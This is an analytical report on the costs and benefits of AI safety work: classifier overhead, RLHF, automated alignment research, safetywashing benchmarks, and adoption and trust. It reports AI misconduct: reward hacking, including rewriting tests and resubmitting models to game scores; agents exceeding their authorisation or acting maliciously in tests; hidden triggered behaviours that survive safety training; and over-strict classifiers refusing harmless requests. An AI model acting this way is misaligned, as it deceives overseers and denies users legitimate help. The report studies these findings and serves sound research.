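A year later, the added computing had fallen to about 1% in the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system screens every conversation with a check that needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. It sends only about 5.5% of traffic on to a classifier that needs more. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. It was also harder to defeat than the older system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one serious weakness but no method that worked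 across all the target questions.

The following figures apply the published rates to a service that receives a million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Requests the same hardware could answer | 808,000 | 990,000 |
| Extra refusals a day | 3,800 | 500 |

If a company's computers were already fully occupied by a million requests a day, adding the first version would force it to buy 23.7% more computing or turn away about 192,000 requests a day. With the later version, it would need 1% more computing or have to turn away about 10,000. If computing costs one cent per request before the safeguard is added, the safeguard's yearly cost falls from about $865,000 to about $37,000.

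The fall in refusals is less certain than the fall in computing. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates come from different samples, one of conversations and the other of requests. Cunningham and colleagues also compared the new system with their own version of the older design on production traffic. The refusal rate was 0.073% for the older design and 0.050% for the new system, a fall of about a third, from 730 refusals a day to 500.

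Other safeguards use more computing. OpenAI wrote, when it introduced its gpt-oss-safeguard models, that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. If the other 84% went to the product itself, safety reasoning added up to about 19% to the computing the product needed. OpenAI's system reviews images and video as well as text and covers many more kinds of harm than weapons, so the gap between its figure and Anthropic's 1% is weak evidence of which company is more efficient.

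### Staff time and delay

Safety testing takes skilled people, but it can be fairly inexpensive. Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's later classifiers, which is about ten months of full-time work for one person. Even at $200 an hour, their time would cost about $340,000. That excludes the pay of the engineers who built the system and the cost of releasing a product late.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how long safeguards can delay a release. In April 2026 the company gave an earlier model of the same class to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. In June it described the safeguards as ready and released Claude Fable 5 generally. The delay was about two months, but some of that time probably went into improvements unrelated to safety, because the June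 model was newer than the April one and less than half the price. The wait also delayed only the release of a model that already existed, whereas some proposals would delay training itself.

Anthropic released the model with deliberately strict safeguards rather than wait longer to refine them, and accepted that they would catch harmless requests. When the safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A weaker answer is better than a refusal, but much of the loss in performance fell on biologists, because at first most requests in their field went to the weaker model.

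The added classifiers were the main source of this inconvenience. Anthropic found that the model itself rarely refused harmless prompts in the areas its ordinary usage policy covers, which made the problem easier to fix after release. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. A later model, Fable 5.1, also had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

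A company can therefore choose, within limits, whether safety work delays a release or leads the model to refuse more requests. Counting only the two months before release leaves out what users lost afterwards, while measuring refusals at launch overstates the lasting loss. Companies have less choice where the law sets the release conditions, and compliance adds further costs.

### Whether research lowers the price

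If safety research reduces the alignment tax, funding it makes safety less of a brake on innovation over time. The best evidence is the classifiers, whose computing costs fell by more than 95% within a year while their protection improved. InstructGPT's training change is an older example, and the work on reasoning models also supports this, but those studies used different models and tests, so their results can't be combined into a single trend.

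All of this evidence concerns fairly well-defined problems. Researchers can write down examples of requests that a model should refuse, train on them and count the failures. This is much harder when they don't know what they are looking for. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in models of five sizes that appeared only in response to a particular trigger. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour, but when they didn't, it survived safety training in four of the five models. Nobody has a safeguard that reliably works when the trigger is unknown, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage overhead one would add.

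More capable models need more safeguards, so the total cost of safety can rise even as a given safeguard gets cheaper. Anthropic's classifiers became very cheap while they covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. But Fable 5 was so much better at hacking and biology that the company extended the classifiers to large parts of both fields, and the share of users affected rose.

AI companies have a strong financial reason to make their safety classifiers more efficient without a grant, so the falling overhead doesn't show that the public should pay for that research. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. If half of that went to serving customers, an overhead of 23.7% on that half would cost about $1.2 billion a quarter, and an overhead of 1% about $50 million. Outside money would probably add more to research on hidden behaviours,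 which companies have less reason to fund because those behaviours may never affect a customer.

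## Safety research that also makes AI more useful

Reducing the burden of safeguards makes safety less of a brake on innovation, but safety work can also make a model more valuable. The best-known example is preference training, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The training lowered some benchmark scores but gave customers a much better product.

### How preference training works

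Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began as alignment research. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a polite answer, so researchers asked people to compare a system's outputs and trained the system to produce the kind people preferred. Early experiments in 2017 used Atari games and simulated robots. Paul Christiano, who led some of this work at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge.

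By 2022 OpenAI's alignment team had applied the method to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. With rankings for about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score.
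3. GPT-3 answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to earn higher scores.

The reward model learns to predict which of two answers a person would choose. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor will prefer either one is 50%. When one answer leads by two points, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without a person reading them.

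The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

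The training used so little computing power that it probably taught GPT-3 few new skills. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it often treated a request as the start of a list of requests. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

Matching the training to what customers wanted also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues trained other versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. Against a common baseline, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, while the FLAN and T0 versions won 30% and 27%. More than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and the public collections prepared models poorly for that kind of work.

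Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models. This is the strongest technical form of the claim that safety research complements innovation. Much of the capability was already in the model, and alignment research let people use it.

But the gains in safety were smaller than the gains in usefulness. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of bias. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to people who give it harmful instructions.

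ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Christiano gives preference training only modest credit for this growth. He thinks the free chat interface and better underlying models mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, replied that preference training was almost the only real difference from GPT-3. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved much worse and apparently hadn't had preference training. That comparison rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods, and another commenter blamed Bing's behaviour on poor training data.

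### Models that game their objectives

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a system can learn to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test that its program can't pass. Safety researchers worry about what a more powerful system would do to reach its target, and customers don't want to pay for work that only looks finished.

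OpenAI tested whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what its instructions authorised. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, but GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent that stays within its instructions is safer and easier to sell.

Outside testers found more problems. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether the task allowed internet access. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports this result and argues that OpenAI trained away particular failures without fixing their cause. The zero result is impressive, but it comes from one test, and the two models differ in many ways besides their training against this behaviour.

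The startup Gray Swan tested models for reward hacking across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, reward hacked in 0.8% of cases, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The rate was 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. If customers experience anything near these rates, solving the problem would make AI much more reliable.

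Interpretability has also produced savings. Anthropic's later safety classifiers are cheap to run largely because they read the main model's internal activity.

### AI that does safety research

More capable AI can also help safety research. Daniel Castro, writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argues in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) that it would give researchers better tools for finding vulnerabilities, interpreting models and testing safeguards. Keeping AI weak would limit some risks, but it would also limit those tools.

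In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. People may face the same difficulty when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct answers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

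*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see one another's code and scores and worked for up to 48 hours.

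On each benchmark, the measure of success was

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before),

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of one gap and none of another scored zero.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, but only 40% for invented claims and 26% for sycophancy. Interpretability research had found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity, and the agents edited that direction to address jailbreaks. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark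 the agents had never seen. The researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but other abilities may have suffered.

The agents also did better than people, but the comparison favoured them. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that had a human proposal. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the labour, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

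Cheap trial and error is valuable in itself. At about $4 an hour for each agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the computing for training. One researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day. But the agents needed monitoring, which caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance.

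In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both figures cover only the ten failures in the study.

### Research without a score

Researchers had a way to measure progress on all of these problems. Much safety research has no such measure because it concerns the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet, so researchers must judge which projects are worth doing before anyone can check the results.

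*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can make such judgments. Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that a particular proposal was clearly better. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that choice 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

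Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because someone who guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. Reversing the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues left the question out.

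The test is a limited measure of judgment. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the human raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models couldn't search the web. A model could also agree with the researchers and still be wrong about which project would succeed.

AI does much better at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed and measurable. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) set eight problems typical of frontier AI development and measured how much compute a model needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert, at about one-thirtieth of the cost per run. Frontier models' efficiency advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

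Capable AI may not speed up safety research enough to keep it level with capabilities. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive.

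*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could also produce a convincing but wrong case that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. A benchmark can catch some of these errors, but when people must judge the argument themselves, they may miss the same mistake the AI missed.

### Less time for harder problems

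Some people in the safety field object when safety research makes AI more useful, the same effect that advocates of the complement framing value. They argue that if preference training made AI more profitable, it attracted investment and brought more dangerous systems closer, leaving less time to work out how to control them.

Christiano answers this objection in a 2023 essay. He argues that safety researchers are a small part of the AI workforce and aren't trying to speed up AI progress, so they should add little to it by accident. He also argues that companies would eventually have adopted preference training anyway. If researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated what their models could do, and progress would have been more abrupt once someone found a way to use those abilities. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close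 to being dangerous, so extra time before then is worth less.

He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks for the release, because he thought it had drawn about $10 billion into AI and pushed Google and Microsoft into a race. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to preference training.

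These are guesses, but they allow a rough comparison. About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. For a group that size, losing four weeks means losing about 85 person-years of work, and losing 16 weeks means losing about 340. By this measure, preference training would have to save safety researchers more work than that to be a net gain. It may well have done so, since many later methods build on it, but the measure ignores what governments and other institutions could have done with the time.

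Another reply to Christiano was that if companies would have developed the method anyway, his work made no difference for good or ill. He answered that doing something sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main effect most science has. This is right, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Christiano found one criticism fairly compelling, which was that he could have waited for others to develop preference training and spent the time on something else. The more ambitious methods he hoped to build on it didn't work well with models of GPT-3's size.

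He also rejected the assumption that any improvement in preference training is progress in alignment. Such training can teach a model to avoid answers that look bad while it still gives wrong answers that look fine. He thought researchers should have to explain which important failure their work addresses.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as safety progress.

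The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and combined them into one capability score for each model, choosing the weights that best captured the differences between models. The combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

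| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people tend to prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9 |
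| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from a capability test. The researchers attribute safetywashing, in which capability gains are passed off as safety progress, to public relations, grant applications that present capability work as safety, and a habit of treating anything from a well-known safety team as safety research.

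The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, because the score also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, which isolates errors in confidence, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

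Research on a topic can be worthwhile even when the correlation is high. InstructGPT, for example, gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, without being any larger. Work on false answers also fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety. But a high correlation suggests that the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so it needs less special funding. The negative correlations point to problems that could grow as models improve.

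Later work has found other faults in safety benchmarks. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and called for better estimates of probability and a clearer account of what the tests can't measure. The correlations may also be out of date, because Ren and colleagues studied models no stronger than those of early 2024, and developers have since trained against several of these failures. Gray Swan's results don't follow capability in any simple way, although the two companies with the lowest rates of reward hacking also make some of the strongest models.

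### Would it happen anyway?

A funder can address both objections by asking whether companies would do the work anyway for commercial reasons. If they would, a grant only gets the work done sooner. Suppose a project would benefit the public by $10 million a year for ten years. If no company would ever do it, the grant produces $100 million in benefits. If a company would finish the same work a year later, the grant produces $10 million, minus any harm from speeding up capabilities.

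The effect of a grant for preference training would have depended on its date. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so a grant then might have brought preference training forward by years. After ChatGPT, every large developer had a reason to pay for it.

Habryka's argument with Christiano suggests one way to check whether companies would develop a safety method without support from the safety field. Habryka would believe that preference training was inevitable only if he saw teams working on it at companies with no connection to the field. Ren and colleagues' correlations offer another check, since work to improve a score that already rises with every larger model probably doesn't need a grant. However, companies may not fix a problem even when they have a commercial motive to do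 so. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were both on the market with reward-hacking rates above 50%.

Where a good benchmark exists, a company can now use AI agents to search for a fix very cheaply, so a funder may achieve more by paying people to build benchmarks for failures that don't have one.

The test can rule out a project but can't show that it is good, because companies turn down bad ideas as well as good but unprofitable ones. Experts also have trouble telling good proposals from bad ones. In Baig and colleagues' study, safety researchers comparing two proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time before they discussed them.

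## Whether safer AI is adopted faster

People who see AI safety as a complement to innovation often argue that it helps by increasing adoption. They reason that when developers make a system safer, users notice, trust it more, and so use it more.

The effect on use depends on every link:

change in use = a × b × c × change in safety.

Here a is how much users' impression of safety improves when actual safety improves by one point, b is how much trust rises with that impression, and c is how much use rises with trust. With invented values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, a ten-point improvement in safety would raise use by only half a point. If users misjudge safety so badly that a is negative, making a system safer would reduce its use.

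### Whether users can tell

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to expect GPT-4o to share their own preferences, and those with more experience of AI were no more accurate. In the paper's mathematical model, improving an AI system's alignment can leave some users worse off, because they respond by delegating decisions they should have made themselves.

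Users can also prefer the less safe system. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. The sycophantic chatbot left people 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured intentions, so it doesn't show how many would have come back.

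Warning users about sycophancy may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used the same sycophantic chatbot, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

People say they value safety. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people gave safety an average importance of 80.5 out of 100, compared with 89.6 for helpfulness. When the same people explained why they had picked a particular answer, safety averaged 72.1 and helpfulness 82.6. Length and formatting, which participants weren't asked about, predicted ratings at least as well as text-based measures of the qualities people said they wanted. Still, people who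 cared more about one of those qualities tended to favour models that other participants had rated highly for it.

### Use has grown without trust

In recent surveys, trust in AI and use of it mostly haven't risen together, although we would expect them to if trust limited use. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the share who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while the share who trusted its information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21%.

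Over a longer period, use of generative AI in Denmark also rose while trust stayed largely unchanged. Elbrønd (2026), in *The use of AI is increasing*, reports that private use rose from about 33% in October 2023 to 62% in December 2025, and use at work from 24% to 56%. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries with earlier data, trust had fallen since 2022 as adoption rose.

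Differences in AI use between countries are also hard to explain by trust. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* puts the use of generative AI in 2025 at 48% in Denmark and 18% in Romania, the highest and lowest rates in the EU. Yet *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) finds similar levels of trust in the two countries.

These figures show that people can adopt AI because it is useful, even if their trust in it doesn't rise. But use might have grown faster still if trust had risen too. Low trust may also limit what people use AI for, or how often. AP-NORC (2026) found that only 11% of US adults used a chatbot daily, up from 6% in 2024. An employee interviewed for *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) used the company's AI search tool but wouldn't sell their house "because of an AI answer".

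That study also suggests that trust was partly a result of use, because employees came to rely on the tool by using it repeatedly and checking its answers. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports that staff at a US state transport department thought Microsoft's Copilot assistant less useful after trying it, but their trust in it barely changed.

### What companies say and do

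Companies say that safety matters to them, at least when it means security. In a survey by the consultancy KPMG (2026), 42% named data privacy and cybersecurity as a barrier to wider use of AI, ahead of data quality at 34% and regulatory uncertainty. Losing customers' data would harm the company itself, so this concern is little evidence of demand for research on catastrophic risks.

Companies that worry about AI's risks are still adopting it. In KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), nearly three in four leaders were at least somewhat concerned about data security, privacy and risk, but 32% of companies were deploying and scaling AI agents and another 27% were coordinating several. Concerns reported in a survey may affect how companies set up a system without stopping them from buying it.

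A later KPMG study linked trust and governance to better results from AI, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *KPMG study links trusted AI to stronger performance*. The link doesn't show that one causes the other, since well-managed companies probably do better at both. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells advice on the subject.

### High-stakes work and the Epic sepsis tool

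National averages could hide a stronger effect in work where mistakes can cause serious harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is a major reason AI spreads slowly in such work. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually simple regression, and none used modern methods such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They argue that the more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate every condition it will meet in use.

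Their example is a tool from Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems. It warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes a University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The tool missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of patients. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the tool gave the sepsis patient the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 77% to 83% in Epic's own tests and 50% for guessing.

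Narayanan and Kapoor blame the tool for using as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so this input made the tool look accurate on old records but was no use as an early warning. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers gave another reason for the gap: Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he thought imprecise.

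The case shows how much harm poor testing can do, but it is an odd example of slow adoption because hundreds of hospitals used the tool despite its faults. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. The original tool was a form of regression, so the problem wasn't an especially complex method.

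Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues compared it with the first on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table shows the range across the four systems, with the alert level set to catch 60% of cases.

| | Original | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis patient scores higher than patient without sepsis (%) | 65–84 | 82–92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) | 7–14 | 13–26 |
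| Organisations using it, August 2025 | more than 100 | 95 |

The second version is better, but most of its warnings are still false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counted every score separately and found about 24 false alerts for each true one. Over 100 organisations still used the original version four years after the Michigan study appeared, so demand didn't end. Epic may have lost some customers because of the study, but nobody has published how many organisations stopped using the model.

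Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better where someone can block the use of AI. They note that regulators enforce many of the limits on high-stakes AI, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Individuals face no such check, and 20% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll asked AI for medical advice. If regulators and hospital boards are what holds AI back, better testing methods could speed adoption by giving them the evidence they need. Public trust would then matter much less than advocates of the chain suppose.

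### After a public failure

Self-driving cars are a clearer case of safety affecting sales. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, which expanded cautiously and had the best safety record, with Cruise and Uber, which were less careful. Waymo became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and later closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They attribute much of the difference to safety. This is plausible, but Cruise's punishment came largely from regulators, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from that of their other differences.

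Chatbot users can leave quickly when they are angry. On 28 February 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, and its chatbot Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the US that day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But users were reacting to a company's values, and ChatGPT had not become less safe to use. The percentage is also not enough to tell how many people left or how many soon returned.

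### Countries outside the rich world

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), a Brookings Institution commentary, argues that poorer countries have the most to gain from safety because they have fewer resources to recover from an attack or a failed project. A 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government cost the country about 2.4% of its annual GDP, and the Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated. The commentary attributes failures like Bataan to neglect of local risks.

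Wiaterek and colleagues' best example of the trust chain is M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone. They say its institutional backing and strong security reassured users, who adopted it widely. However, checking an AI system's medical advice is harder than checking whether money arrived. They also write that public trust in AI is already high in these countries. If so, a lack of trust can't be the main obstacle to adoption, and the case for safety there rests more on avoiding losses and attracting foreign investors. They argue by analogy throughout and don't measure any effect on AI adoption.

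### What outside testing does for demand

Aviation and medicines are the usual precedents for the idea that outside testing helps an industry grow. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft, and patients who recover can't be sure the drug worked. Narayanan and Kapoor include early aviation among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the consequences.

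Some invented numbers show how testing could raise demand. Suppose half the sepsis tools on the market save a hospital $300,000 a year and the other half cost it $200,000 in wasted work. A hospital that can't tell them apart expects to gain $50,000 on average, so it won't pay a price of $100,000. Now suppose an outside test passes every good tool and a fraction q of the bad ones. In thousands of dollars, the average value of a tool that passes is

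(300 − 200q) / (1 + q),

which is above the price of 100 whenever q is less than two-thirds. Even a fairly weak test would create a market, without making any of the tools safer.

But this works only if buyers start out cautious. Many hospitals bought Epic's tool without testing it, and the participants in He and colleagues' experiment overestimated how close AI was to human preferences. Honest test results would at first put such buyers off. The historical evidence can't show how large either effect is, because flying also became cheaper and faster as it became safer, and all three changes contributed to the growth in passenger numbers.

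The comparison is weaker still for frontier models. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions and doses, whereas people use the same general-purpose model to write software, plan holidays and ask about chest pain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that harm often depends on context the model lacks, since the same persuasive email could be marketing or part of a fraud. Even a tool with one purpose can behave differently between sites. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had to raise an alert at a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of cases. The precedents therefore fit a particular AI product, tested where people will use it, much better than they fit the general-purpose model it is built on.

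### Reliability and rare catastrophes

Customers can judge reliability for themselves, so David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, is plausibly right that the market already rewards it. The risk of rare catastrophes is much harder to judge from experience. If a system has completed n independent tasks without a failure, a user can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. A company that gives an agent 100 tasks a day could rule out a failure rate of one in 20 within a day, because that takes only 60 tasks without a failure. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take three million such tasks, or about 82 years.

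Like the developers Trout describes, buyers have little reason to pay to prevent harm that would mostly fall on others. Faster adoption is therefore a good reason to fund work on preventing invented facts or unreliable agents, but a poor reason to fund work on preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

A catastrophe could still reduce adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nuclear power provoked a backlash in many countries, which most observers think severely limited its growth. The Singapore group similarly argued that trusted AI would avoid a public backlash. But a backlash would hurt careful companies as well as careless ones, as American nuclear plant owners realised after Three Mile Island. Extra caution would therefore win a company few customers.

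## Why competition turns safety into a cost

A careful company may win few extra customers, and it may fall behind because the staff and chips it uses for safety aren't available for building its next model. If being first is valuable enough, each developer gains by taking a little less care, even though all of them could be better off if everyone took more. Safety can then complement innovation across the industry while slowing each company that invests in it.

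Companies are under strong pressure to compete. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and frontier developers will have to outpace competitors to profit from it.

### The first racing model

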